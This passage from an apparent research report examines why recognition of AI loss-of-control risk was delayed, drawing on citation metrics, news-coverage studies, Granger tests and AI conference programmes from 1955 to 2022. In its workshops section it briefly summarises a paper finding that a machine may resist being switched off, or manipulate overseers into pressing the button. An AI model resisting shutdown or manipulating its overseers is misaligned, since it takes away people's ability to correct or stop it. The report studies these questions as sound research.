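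| 1 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.75 | 6.75 | 1 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The coefficient is 3.25 + 5.5 + 6.75 = 15.5. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when the count is furthest below the line, which here is year 3. A paper scores 0 if its citations rise in a straight line or peak in the year it comes out.

They calculated the score for more than 22 million papers. A 1951 physics paper that attracted few citations until 1994 scored 1,722. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping only the order in time, the highest score was 30, so the toy paper's 15.5 would not be unusual.

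Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores that would separate sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the coefficient needs no parameters, but users must still choose the score at which they call a paper a sleeping beauty. The percentage of computing publications from 1965 that score lower than Good's would be more informative than a cutoff.

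The coefficient also uses raw counts, so growth in the field alone can raise a paper's score. If a field publishes 100, 100, 200, 400 and then 1,000 papers a year, and exactly 1% of them cite an old paper each year, that paper receives 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 citations. It scores about 4.9, although interest in it never changed. Scaling each year's count to the size of the field in the last year gives 10 citations every year and a score of 0. Measurements of papers from the 1960s need this correction because AI research has grown enormously since then.

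Ke and colleagues also suggest that some papers go unnoticed for a long time because their topic is premature, and that this can happen even when the authors are famous. Their example is a 1935 paper on quantum theory by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which is among the top sleepers in physics. The same explanation could apply to Wiener, who was also famous. But without separate evidence that his topic was premature, calling it premature only restates that it was neglected.

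### The missing study of Good and Wiener

No published study appears to trace the yearly citations of Good's paper or Wiener's article. Writers often call Good a neglected prophet, and they may be right, but nobody has yet shown it with citation data.

*Forsaking your own* (2025) provides a model for such a study. It traces citations to the 1980 paper in which the information scientist Eugene Garfield coined the term "delayed recognition". Few people other than Garfield himself cited the paper for the next 28 years, and citations picked up only after van Raan had drawn attention to the subject.

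A study of Good and Wiener would begin by collecting every citation of their work, which would be difficult. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) dates Good's paper to 1965 and *Scientists in silico?* (2017) dates it to 1966, so a database might list the same paper as two works. Databases also cover books and technical reports from that period poorly, and AI researchers of the 1970s relied heavily on technical reports.

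The researcher would then scale the counts to the size of the field and compare them with controls. For Good's 1965 paper, these could be the other chapters in the same volume, and for Wiener's, other articles that *Science* published in 1960. The researcher could also compare Good's paper with his 1970 article *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers*, in which he returned to the subject and proposed an association to discuss it. Later writers have given the 1970 article far less attention. If citations to the 1965 paper rose sharply after years of neglect and citations to the 1970 article did not, the danger's growing plausibility can't be the whole reason, since both texts describe the danger.

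The next step is to code why each author cites the work. Good's introduction and his section on the value of ultraintelligent machines fill about six of the paper's first fifty pages. Most of the rest is about information retrieval and a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. In the citation total, a psychologist who cited Good in 1970 for his views on brain cells counts the same as Vinge.

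Even papers that quote Good's famous passage may leave out his warning. *Data Science at the Singularity* credits Good with having the idea of an intelligence explosion before Kurzweil and praises his style, then returns to its own subject with the words "Back to Earth". *Scientists in silico?* follows the quotation with Bertram Bowden's joke that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Both end the quotation at the last invention that people need ever make, omitting Good's condition that the machine must tell us how to keep it under control. A citation count would therefore include both papers as recognition of a warning they don't repeat.

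Coders should record whether the author cites the work for what it says about the danger, only for the idea of self-improving machines, for something unrelated, or to reject it. If the author gives reasons for rejecting it, coders should record those too. Two coders should classify each passage separately, without seeing its date.

The results could distinguish between the accounts. If progress in AI revived interest in Good's paper, most of those who first cited it after 2012 should have had no ties to the Oxford or Berkeley institutes. If most of them had written with someone at one of the institutes, or with a co-author of someone there, that would favour the epistemic community account. The passages from before 2000 matter most for the no-delay account, which would gain support if, say, a third of those that mention ultraintelligent machines gave a reason for doubting them. If nearly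 all the passages from before 2000 were about brain cells and information retrieval, that would suggest that few readers considered the warning at all.

### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship can show whether AI safety researchers form their own network, which is part of what Haas meant by an epistemic community. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed from the keywords in the author's papers, and built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

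Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Two groups of equal size that mixed at random would produce about 50%. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author on each side were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

The divide is real, but less sharp than the headline figure of 83.1% makes it look. Just over half of the 4,564 authors were mixed, meaning their papers contained keywords from both safety and ethics. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent with those authors having been left out or assigned to one side. If so, the 83.1% describes people near the two extremes better than the whole field.

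Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the network's overall structure.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. The study shows that safety researchers seldom write papers with ethics researchers, but Haas's theory requires a network that is distinct from AI research in general. *Whose Safety?* gives some reason to doubt that safety researchers are so separate, because 97.1% of its safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing. A proper test would compare safety authors with another speciality of similar size, such as causal inference, to see which group writes fewer papers with outsiders.

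These data also describe a network that existed after 2020, so they cannot show whether the lack of one held back recognition in 1990 or 2005. A researcher could try to map the earlier period, but much of the evidence is outside the databases. Juric and colleagues note that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comment threads, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. In the formal literature, publication counts can make one person look like a group of researchers. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, the most prolific author found by Azmi and colleagues, has 25 of the 608 documents, as many as the whole of Oxford.

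### Which accounts the counts favour

For the half-century after Turing's talk, the existing counts favour nobody, because their search terms could hardly have found anything from those years.

Deep learning took off in 2012 and *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but Scopus contains only two or three documents a year on "AI safety" until the end of 2016. These counts fit poorly with the idea that attention follows progress in AI within a year or two, or that a single policy entrepreneur's book was enough to attract it. The number of documents rose in 2017, after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had given researchers five problems to work on, as the stricter version of multiple streams theory predicts.

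That is the best bibliometric evidence for the theory, but it's fragile. A program beat a world champion at Go in the year *Concrete Problems* appeared, so the capability account could also explain the rise. The broader topics that Juric and colleagues counted had begun to grow in 2015, before the paper appeared. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that dates increasing growth from 2016, assumes that the spread of deep learning explains part of it. A researcher could settle the matter by counting papers on each of the five problems under their older names, before and after 2016. If the combined total rose no faster after the paper than before it, the paper did little more than give the work a label.

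The data from after 2022 support the capability account more clearly. The number of Scopus documents on AI safety was flat in 2022, nearly doubled in 2023 and more than doubled again in 2024. Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences rose about a year later, roughly the time it takes to do a study and get it accepted. ETO and Bernardelli and Giudici also found a jump in 2023. All these studies draw on overlapping sets of papers, so together they are much weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

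A surge this soon after ChatGPT might be two or three times as likely under the capability account as under the epistemic community account. It is about equally likely under the capability and multiple streams accounts, because language models alarmed researchers and also gave them something to experiment on, which red-teaming and alignment training require. Governments took up the subject in the same months, which probably brought money as well.

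Counts of research papers are only indirect evidence of why governments were late, because ministers rarely cite what they have read. They also cannot distinguish scientists who read Good and dismissed him from those who never read him, because neither group cited him.

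## What news coverage shows

Ministers are much more likely to read newspapers than research papers, so news coverage is a better guide than citations to what governments could have known about AI risk. The most informative coverage comes from before ChatGPT, and especially from before deep learning took off in 2012, because newspapers all write about AI at once when a new system becomes famous.

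### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the longest series. They collected every article that the New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism on five-point scales, and ticked any hopes and concerns they found in it. One concern on the list was loss of control over powerful AI systems, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

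The workers often disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed a concern, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many votes to require before accepting it. They compared the options on another concern from the list, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked. In the table, precision is the share of accepted paragraphs that express the concern, and recall is the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that were accepted.

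| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

They counted a mention if just one of the three workers marked it, because many of the concerns were rare. Even with this lenient rule, they found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. Recall appears perfect only because nobody checked the paragraphs that all three workers had passed over. Precision may be lower for loss of control, which is harder to recognise than a military drone. If precision is about the same, roughly 187 of the 231 mentions are genuine.

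AI's share of all articles fell after 1987, when the field entered an "AI winter" (a slump in funding and interest). It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Chuan and colleagues found that five American newspapers also discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks from 2009 to 2018, but described the risks more specifically.

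The percentage of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the series. As with safety's share of research papers, the rise means that something drew reporters to this fear in particular, not just to AI. Fast and Horvitz found the same trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, although Reddit users and reporters were presumably reacting to the same events.

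The size of the increase is much less certain, because 231 mentions in thirty years is fewer than eight a year. To take an invented example, if 4 of 200 AI articles from the late 1980s mentioned loss of control and 6% of recent ones did, the share would appear to have tripled. But a true share between about 0.5% and 5% could easily have produced 4 articles out of 200, so the real increase could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 12-fold.

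Some of the mentions may also come from the arts pages. Fast and Horvitz's examples of losing control were fictional. A review of *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that outwits its maker, would probably count as much as an interview with a scientist worried about AI.

### The rise of 2009

Coverage of AI took off about three years before the deep-learning results of 2012. The capability account, which says that attention follows progress in AI, predicts that it would take off after them. Defenders of that account can reply that machines were already improving by 2009. Researchers were returning to neural networks for language and perception, and voice recognition was among the subjects the New York Times most often linked with AI between 2005 and 2009.

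That reply counts smaller improvements as advances, but reporters had been able to write about advances of that size before. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and coverage did not rise comparably. The defenders need to explain why better voice recognition would have increased coverage more than Kasparov's defeat did.

Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the rise "unclear". They note that it followed both the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting Horvitz had organised on AI's long-term future. Their counts are yearly, so they can't show whether the rise began before or after the story appeared in July 2009. If their database includes the technology blogs that the New York Times ran in those years, part of the rise may reflect a change in what the newspaper published.

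The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported that computer scientists had met privately in February at Asilomar, California, to debate whether research that might lead to loss of human control needed limits. It also traced the intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper and described how Vinge had popularised the idea, so the argument that Good had found rare outside science fiction was now on a front page.

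The story gave readers both the warning and the experts' doubts. According to it, the scientists generally discounted highly centralised superintelligence and were more worried about lost jobs, criminals using AI and robots that kill. A computer scientist wrote that week in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the story resembled bad science fiction. He was less dismissive of the people involved, one of whom, David McAllester, had told him that machines would definitely outthink humans eventually, possibly within a couple of decades.

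The story pairs a warning with a rebuttal, as the no-delay account predicts, but it gives hardly any of the scientists' reasons. It would fit the account better if they had explained why they thought superintelligence unlikely.

The story also gives two explanations of why the scientists met. Near the beginning, it describes them as impressed and alarmed by advances in AI, which fits the capability account. Horvitz, however, told the reporter that they would have had to make some statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati", meaning technologists such as Kurzweil, who had been promoting the singularity for years. In his version, popular writers alarmed the public, public discussion prompted the researchers to respond, and their response then made the news.

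The date of the story also depended on the scientists, some of whom began to discuss the February meeting with outsiders only in July. The organisers' web page, AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists a *New Scientist* article published two days after the *New York Times* story. No new system appeared that week that would explain why both publications covered the subject.

But one story cannot have sustained a six-year rise in coverage, and most of the extra articles were about AI in general. The early date is evidence against a version of the capability account that begins in 2012, with a likelihood ratio of probably 2 at most.

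### "Existential risk" in the British press

In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for items containing "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, with an upturn around 2017 or 2018. About 200 were in UK newspapers.

The first UK item is from October 2007, when the *Daily Telegraph* previewed a television series by the physicist Michio Kaku, with Bostrom and Kurzweil among the guests. This date is weak evidence of when the British press first noticed AI risk, because Nerlich's search would miss a 2003 review of Rees's *Our Final Century* that described the same danger in other words.

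Nerlich also read the UK items and described what prompted them. The 2012 items followed the opening of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn readers of the *Independent* not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. Later items followed Musk's warnings and an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015, a report by 26 experts on malicious uses of AI in 2018, and a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in 2020. Of the pre-ChatGPT items she quotes, only a 2017 article about a Go-playing program reports a new system as news.

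These prompts look like the work of policy entrepreneurs and an expert network. The same few people, above all Bostrom, Rees and Musk, reappear for years. But Nerlich chose her examples by hand for a short survey, and she attributes the 2017 upturn partly to advances in machine learning. Reporters also need an occasion to write, so even if such advances had made editors more willing to run these stories, the immediate prompt would still have been a book or a letter.

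The upturn in Nerlich's counts came in 2017, the same year as the first rise in Scopus documents on "AI safety". Both counts depend on texts using a particular phrase. Fast and Horvitz had workers judge meaning instead, and found that concern about loss of control was rising before the middle of 2016. So the vocabulary may have spread in 2017, but the worry itself was probably older. Nerlich also did not divide her counts by the growing number of articles about AI.

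### World news since 2022

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how much of the recent coverage concerns catastrophe. The study gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them and sorted the effects into categories.

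| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Existential risks appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the AI articles in the sample. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned these risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

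All these percentages are rough. GPT-4o placed about 15% of a test set in plainly wrong categories, and the researchers lost about three-quarters of the articles they tried to collect to paywalls and dead links. The existential category also includes war and the deployment of nuclear weapons, not only AI escaping control.

A different definition nearly tripled the figure. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries over the same months. The taxonomy they used puts loss of control in a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of American and 21.4% of Israeli articles, the highest shares among the six countries. But the category covers chatbots with weak guardrails as well as human extinction. Within it, left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about unreliable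 systems, and right-leaning ones about mass harm and extinction.

Both studies pool almost three years of coverage, so neither can show when attention changed. They do suggest that the volume of coverage is a poor explanation of why governments took up the risk of extinction in 2023. If ministers had followed the newspapers' priorities, they would have put jobs and political deception well ahead of extinction. Tone may have mattered more. Magalhães and Smit found that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change between 2020 and 2023, according to the University of Manchester's summary of their study, *Less hype, more drama*.

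*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) counts, year by year, the *Wall Street Journal* articles that contain at least one of 33 terms for AI and at least one of 139 words related to risk, such as "danger" or "crisis". Their share of the newspaper's coverage was low before 2016, then rose from 0.31% that year to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022.

The 25-fold rise doesn't measure attention to AI risk in this report's sense, because an article about a chip maker's risky share price could meet both conditions. When Shen grouped the articles by topic and matched the topics to risk categories, the category that includes loss of control got a weight of zero. This means the subject was too rare or too scattered to form a topic of its own. Her method discards weak matches, so there could still be individual articles on the subject, and one that she collected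 has a headline about a scientist's fear of human extinction.

Later series have the same limitation. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found that AI appeared in around 10% of stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of AI mishaps, had more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The OECD, which runs a similar monitor, notes that such incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news, although coverage of them has grown.

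No published series appears to track news coverage of loss of control alone from 2016 to 2026. To extend Fast and Horvitz's series, researchers could first check that a language model reproduces the workers' ratings of the earlier articles, then have both people and the model apply the original definition to the later ones.

### Newspapers before 1986

Fast and Horvitz analysed coverage from 1986 onward because the New York Times provides full text only from that year. For 1956 to 1986 they had only abstracts, of which 247 mentioned robots and 40 mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977. In the 1950s the newspaper usually used "robot" to mean a guided missile, and in the next two decades it often used the word for a spacecraft. The first article expressing concern about AI and jobs appeared in the early 1980s.

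Abstracts of only a sentence or two are likely to leave out warnings, and reporters in the 1950s used other names for these machines. But fear of computers did appear in print. According to Penn State, a researcher named Yood came across boxes of 1950s and 1960s newspaper cartoons and magazine articles in IBM's archives that reflected this fear. Much of it concerned jobs, as in the 1957 film *Desk Set*, where a computer fires a whole research department.

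*Imagining the thinking machine* (Natale and Ballatore, 2020) fills part of the gap by analysing articles on AI in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the early 1970s. It traces how the idea of a machine that could perfectly simulate the human mind became a powerful myth. A researcher could count how many of those articles mention a danger and how many give reasons for dismissing it.

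Digitised newspapers would allow a larger study. The researcher would search for "giant brain", "electronic brain", "thinking machine", "robot" and "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence", then have people judge the meaning of each passage. Scanning software misreads old newsprint, so the researcher should also read some complete issues by hand to estimate how many articles the search misses. If fifty local papers print the same news agency report on Wiener, the researcher should treat them as evidence of how widely his warning spread, but not as fifty independent judgements that it was newsworthy.

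Wiener would be a good starting point because his name is easy to search for. The researcher would collect every item that mentions him from 1948, when *Cybernetics* appeared, to his death in 1964. Coders would record whether each item concerns lost jobs, weapons, machines escaping control, or only Wiener himself. They would also note any reply to his warnings and the reasons given. If the search misses TIME's portrait of him as a prophet, it is too narrow.

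The no-delay account would gain support if at least a quarter of the news items about machines escaping control included a reasoned reply. It would lose some support if nearly all the news items were about automation and jobs, because readers would have had little chance to weigh the danger that Wiener described in 1960.

The early decades can also test the capability account in a way that recent ones cannot, because the public had impressive machines to react to but no organised network was campaigning about them. *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) describes the press conference of February 1946 that introduced one of the first large electronic computers. In 1952 American television used a computer to forecast the presidential election. If articles about machines taking control multiplied for several years after such events, capability alone can hold reporters' attention. If they faded within weeks,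 lasting attention probably needs people who keep giving the press something to report.

### Testing whether news leads research

Horvitz thought that public talk had moved the scientists. The standard way to look for such an order in data is a Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger. It asks whether past values of one series help to predict another, after allowing for the second series' own past. Let $N_t$ be the number of news articles on AI risk in month $t$ and $R_t$ the number of research papers. The test fits

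$$N_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i N_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \beta_j R_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the equation fails to predict. If the $\beta_j$ are jointly different from zero, past research helps to predict news, and economists say that research "Granger-causes" news. The researcher then swaps the two series and repeats the test. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (2018) used an equation of this form to show that Russian coverage of the United States followed changes in the Russian stock market within a month, and ran the test in reverse as well.

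Tests can find that media attention predicts public attention and also that public attention predicts media attention. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) compared the two for 37,056 pairs of countries. Media attention predicted public attention in 2,594 pairs, and public attention predicted media attention in 5,817. At the study's 5% threshold, about 1,850 pairs would pass in each direction by chance, even if neither kind of attention affected the other.

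A shared cause is a worse problem because it can produce a strong result that isn't due to chance. Suppose that no researcher reads a newspaper, but each new AI system leads to ten news articles in the same year and, because research takes time, twenty papers the next year. News coverage would then predict the number of papers a year later without influencing it.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
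| New systems | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| News articles | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Research papers | n/a | 20 | 80 | 40 | 100 |

If new AI systems prompted both news articles and research papers, and the number of papers was always exactly twice the previous year's number of articles, a Granger test would wrongly indicate that news drives research. ChatGPT's release probably made the real data misleading in the same way. Newspapers reacted within weeks, while safety's share of papers at the leading conferences rose about a year later.

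Researchers sometimes mistake prediction for causation when they interpret the test. Singh (2018), in *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, found that features of news coverage predicted American federal legislation and called framing "a causal predictor" of it. But reporters cover a bill for months before Congress passes it, so the coverage would come first even if it changed no votes. *Triggered* (2026), a study of news and online communities, is more careful. Some of its models failed a check for leftover patterns over time, and it warns that shared shocks could be responsible, in which case the order of events can't be interpreted reliably.

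Adding a measure of AI progress to the equation would help, since in the invented example news would then add nothing to the prediction. But real measures of progress are imperfect, and whatever they miss can still look like the influence of news. The researcher should also date papers by submission date, because publication delays alone can make research seem to follow the news.

The years before 2016 may have too little data for any version of the test. Fast and Horvitz's 231 mentions average about 0.6 a month, so most months have none. Grouping them by year leaves about thirty observations from which to estimate several coefficients.

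A better test would use changes in coverage unrelated to AI. A warning published in the week of an earthquake or an election gets less space than one published in a quiet week, whatever its merits. A researcher could list the main reports, books and open letters on AI risk from 2000 to 2022, record how crowded the news was when each appeared, and count how many new authors took up each one's subject over the next two years. If news coverage draws people into research, the warnings from quiet weeks should have attracted more new authors.

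## What conference programmes and expert surveys show

Conference programmes show what AI researchers were willing to discuss in front of their colleagues, while news coverage shows what the public could have known about AI risk. Organisers publish a programme before the meeting, so nobody can revise it later to look far-sighted, and most sessions have a date, a title and a named organiser. A programme also records how a committee divided limited time between subjects. Such committees are the field's gatekeepers, and they take the place of ministers when analysts apply multiple streams theory to research.

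A conference programme lists only what the committee accepted. If AI risk is missing, the committee may have rejected a session on it, or nobody may have proposed one.

### Dartmouth in 1955 and IJCAI in 1973

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the 1955 proposal that named artificial intelligence. They wanted ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500, a little over half what they had asked for. They wrote in the opening passage, quoted in Dr. Dobb's, that they planned to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, "and improve themselves".

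The field's first agenda included self-improving machines as a goal, ten years before Good's paper. None of the proposal's seven topics was about keeping such machines under control. The omission is weak evidence, because people who ask a foundation for money rarely discuss how their work might end badly.

The years that followed fit the capability account less well. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Some of the first AI researchers then thought that human-level machines might take only a couple of decades to build. If the prospect of powerful machines were enough to draw attention to their dangers, the conference programmes of those years should include sessions on the subject. Defenders of the account can reply that only actual performance counts, and that the AI systems of the 1960s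 were weak, but then they can't use researchers' optimism to measure capability in later periods either.

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) did take up social questions in 1973, with three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI, according to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973). The combination of topics suggests that researchers wanted to explain what their work was for because their funding was at risk. Some of the histories that Muehlhauser read date the first slump in AI funding to about that year, when the American military's research agency was cutting back and a critical report was turning the British government against the field.

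The proceedings also include *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), by two researchers at Lockheed and two at the Stanford Research Institute. It lists products that AI might make possible and reports a Delphi study of their effects on society. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The same researchers described what is apparently the same study for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). They had consulted 41 AI experts, and the three rounds of questions took each expert about five hours. Some experts disliked the method and answered half-heartedly. The researchers mention a forthcoming report to the National Science Foundation under a project number, so the foundation probably paid for part of the work.

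They worried about unemployment, about fewer people making decisions, and about complete dependence on machines for tasks such as economic forecasting. Some mobile robots were already fast and strong enough to hurt people. They suggested a review board, like those in medicine, that could include AI researchers and legal and political advisers. It could recommend legislation, set standards and keep decision-makers informed. The paper's list of potentially dangerous products, as Aird & Berlis' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* summarises it, includes automatic identification, mobile robots and robot tutors, but not machines that outwit their makers.

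In Kingdon's terms, the review board was a solution available long before governments saw a problem. But Firschein and colleagues had designed it for robots that injure people and programs that make antisocial judgements, so its failure to catch on tells us little about how governments would have responded to a proposal on loss of control. Researchers also paid the study little attention. The ACM Digital Library, a large database of computing research, had recorded one citation of it by May 2016.

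### A worry without a session

People in the field were more alarmed than the 1973 programme suggests. Donald Michie, a leading AI researcher at Edinburgh, published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. The poll included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, about half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

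Michie did not explain how the 67 came to take part or how many people refused, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Those who skipped the question on takeover may have thought it silly. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that researchers had never thought of the danger. It is also evidence against the no-delay account, which is consistent only with the answers of the half who chose "negligible". The other half had apparently not discounted the danger, yet the sessions at IJCAI a year later were about funding, applications and impact.

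The poll's respondents may have thought there was plenty of time. According to Muehlhauser's figures from the 1973 paper, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years. Or they may have had nothing to propose, which would favour multiple streams theory. Without knowing their reasons, we can't tell from the poll which explanation is right.

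In June 1972 a working party met at Lake Como under the auspices of the Rockefeller Foundation and considered how computer networks might come to run a city's telephones, traffic, police and banks. Its members saw a danger that city dwellers would depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control. They discussed countermeasures, including procedures for auditing programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. Today's interpretability researchers have a similar aim, but the 1972 meeting was small and was not part of any conference programme.

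### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned the study behind the Asilomar meeting that later made the front page of the New York Times. In the terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect that machines would surpass human intelligence, and to examine "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the long term.

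AAAI convened the panel and lists 25 participants, none of them on the staff of the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. They worked in three groups by email and phone for several months before the meeting in February 2009. The chairs' report names no outside funder.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel's members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and were sceptical of it, of a coming singularity, and of large-scale loss of control. They still agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could estimate how likely one was. The group also proposed outreach to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable.

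This is the strongest evidence so far for the no-delay account, at least for 2009. Leading researchers discussed the argument for months and mostly rejected it, but they published little of their reasoning. The chairs note that progress had been steady and that AI scientists themselves found its pace somewhat disappointing, a reason the capability account would also predict. *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) reappeared in a book on the singularity three years later, still as an interim report, so a fuller statement may never have been published.

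The group's work did reach a main conference programme. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announces a one-hour invited panel in Pasadena on 15 July, ten days before the newspaper story. If we simply counted sessions on loss of control to measure rising concern, this one would add to the total, even though the speakers were presenting the work of a group that mostly thought the concern was misplaced.

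*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that long-running study of AI's effects to the panel, so the panel helped to produce a lasting institution even though its verdict was sceptical.

### Puerto Rico and the workshops

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit less than a year old, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worked on AI risk. The institute and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, helped pay for the meeting. The meeting was separate from any society's annual conference, so no programme committee had to approve it. Within two weeks Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that summer the institute announced grants to 37 projects.

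Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, apparently prepared the slides *Intelligence Explosion* for this meeting, and the institute published them. In them he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency in 2009. The warnings had come from outside AI, and members had found them too alarmist. By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

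Selman's testimony supports two accounts. If researchers discounted the early warnings partly because they came from outsiders, the warners lacked the recognised expertise that Haas's theory requires. But the change of mind came as machines improved, which the capability account predicts. Scientists would probably rather say that evidence changed their minds than that a persuasive host or a donor did, so Selman's explanation justifies a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 at most in favour of the capability account.

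The main conferences began to host workshops on the subject in the same years. These are side events for which the conference usually provides the room and participants pay a fee, so a workshop needs a willing organiser more than a donor.

AAAI's conference in Austin later that January included a workshop on AI and ethics, where Nate Soares of MIRI and his co-authors presented a paper on machines with an off switch. According to Burden and colleagues, the paper showed that a machine will resist being switched off if it values this too little, and will try to make its overseers press the button if it values it too much. AAAI must have accepted the workshop in 2014, before the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's donation, so neither can explain its inclusion. From 2019 AAAI also hosted SafeAI, a workshop that covered both questions of this kind and ordinary engineering safety, and had an organiser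 from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, researchers held a workshop on aligned AI in 2017 and another on machine-learning safety in December 2022. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped to organise both, and Open Philanthropy sponsored the second. The second took place nine days after the release of ChatGPT, but the organisers had called for papers months earlier, so ChatGPT did not prompt it. The epistemic community account predicts such an overlap between organisers and authors, though two workshops are a very small sample.

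### How to count sessions

A proper count would apply the same coding scheme to every session in the programmes of IJCAI since 1969, AAAI since 1980 and NeurIPS since 1987.

| Item | Codes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session type | Invited talk or panel; ordinary paper session; tutorial; workshop | Separates the main programme from side events |
| Topic | Loss of control or catastrophe; other safety; social impact; none of these | Keeps unemployment and faulty robots apart from AI risk |
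| Stance | Mostly treats the danger as serious; mostly doubts it; mixed | Stops the 2009 panel from counting as alarm |
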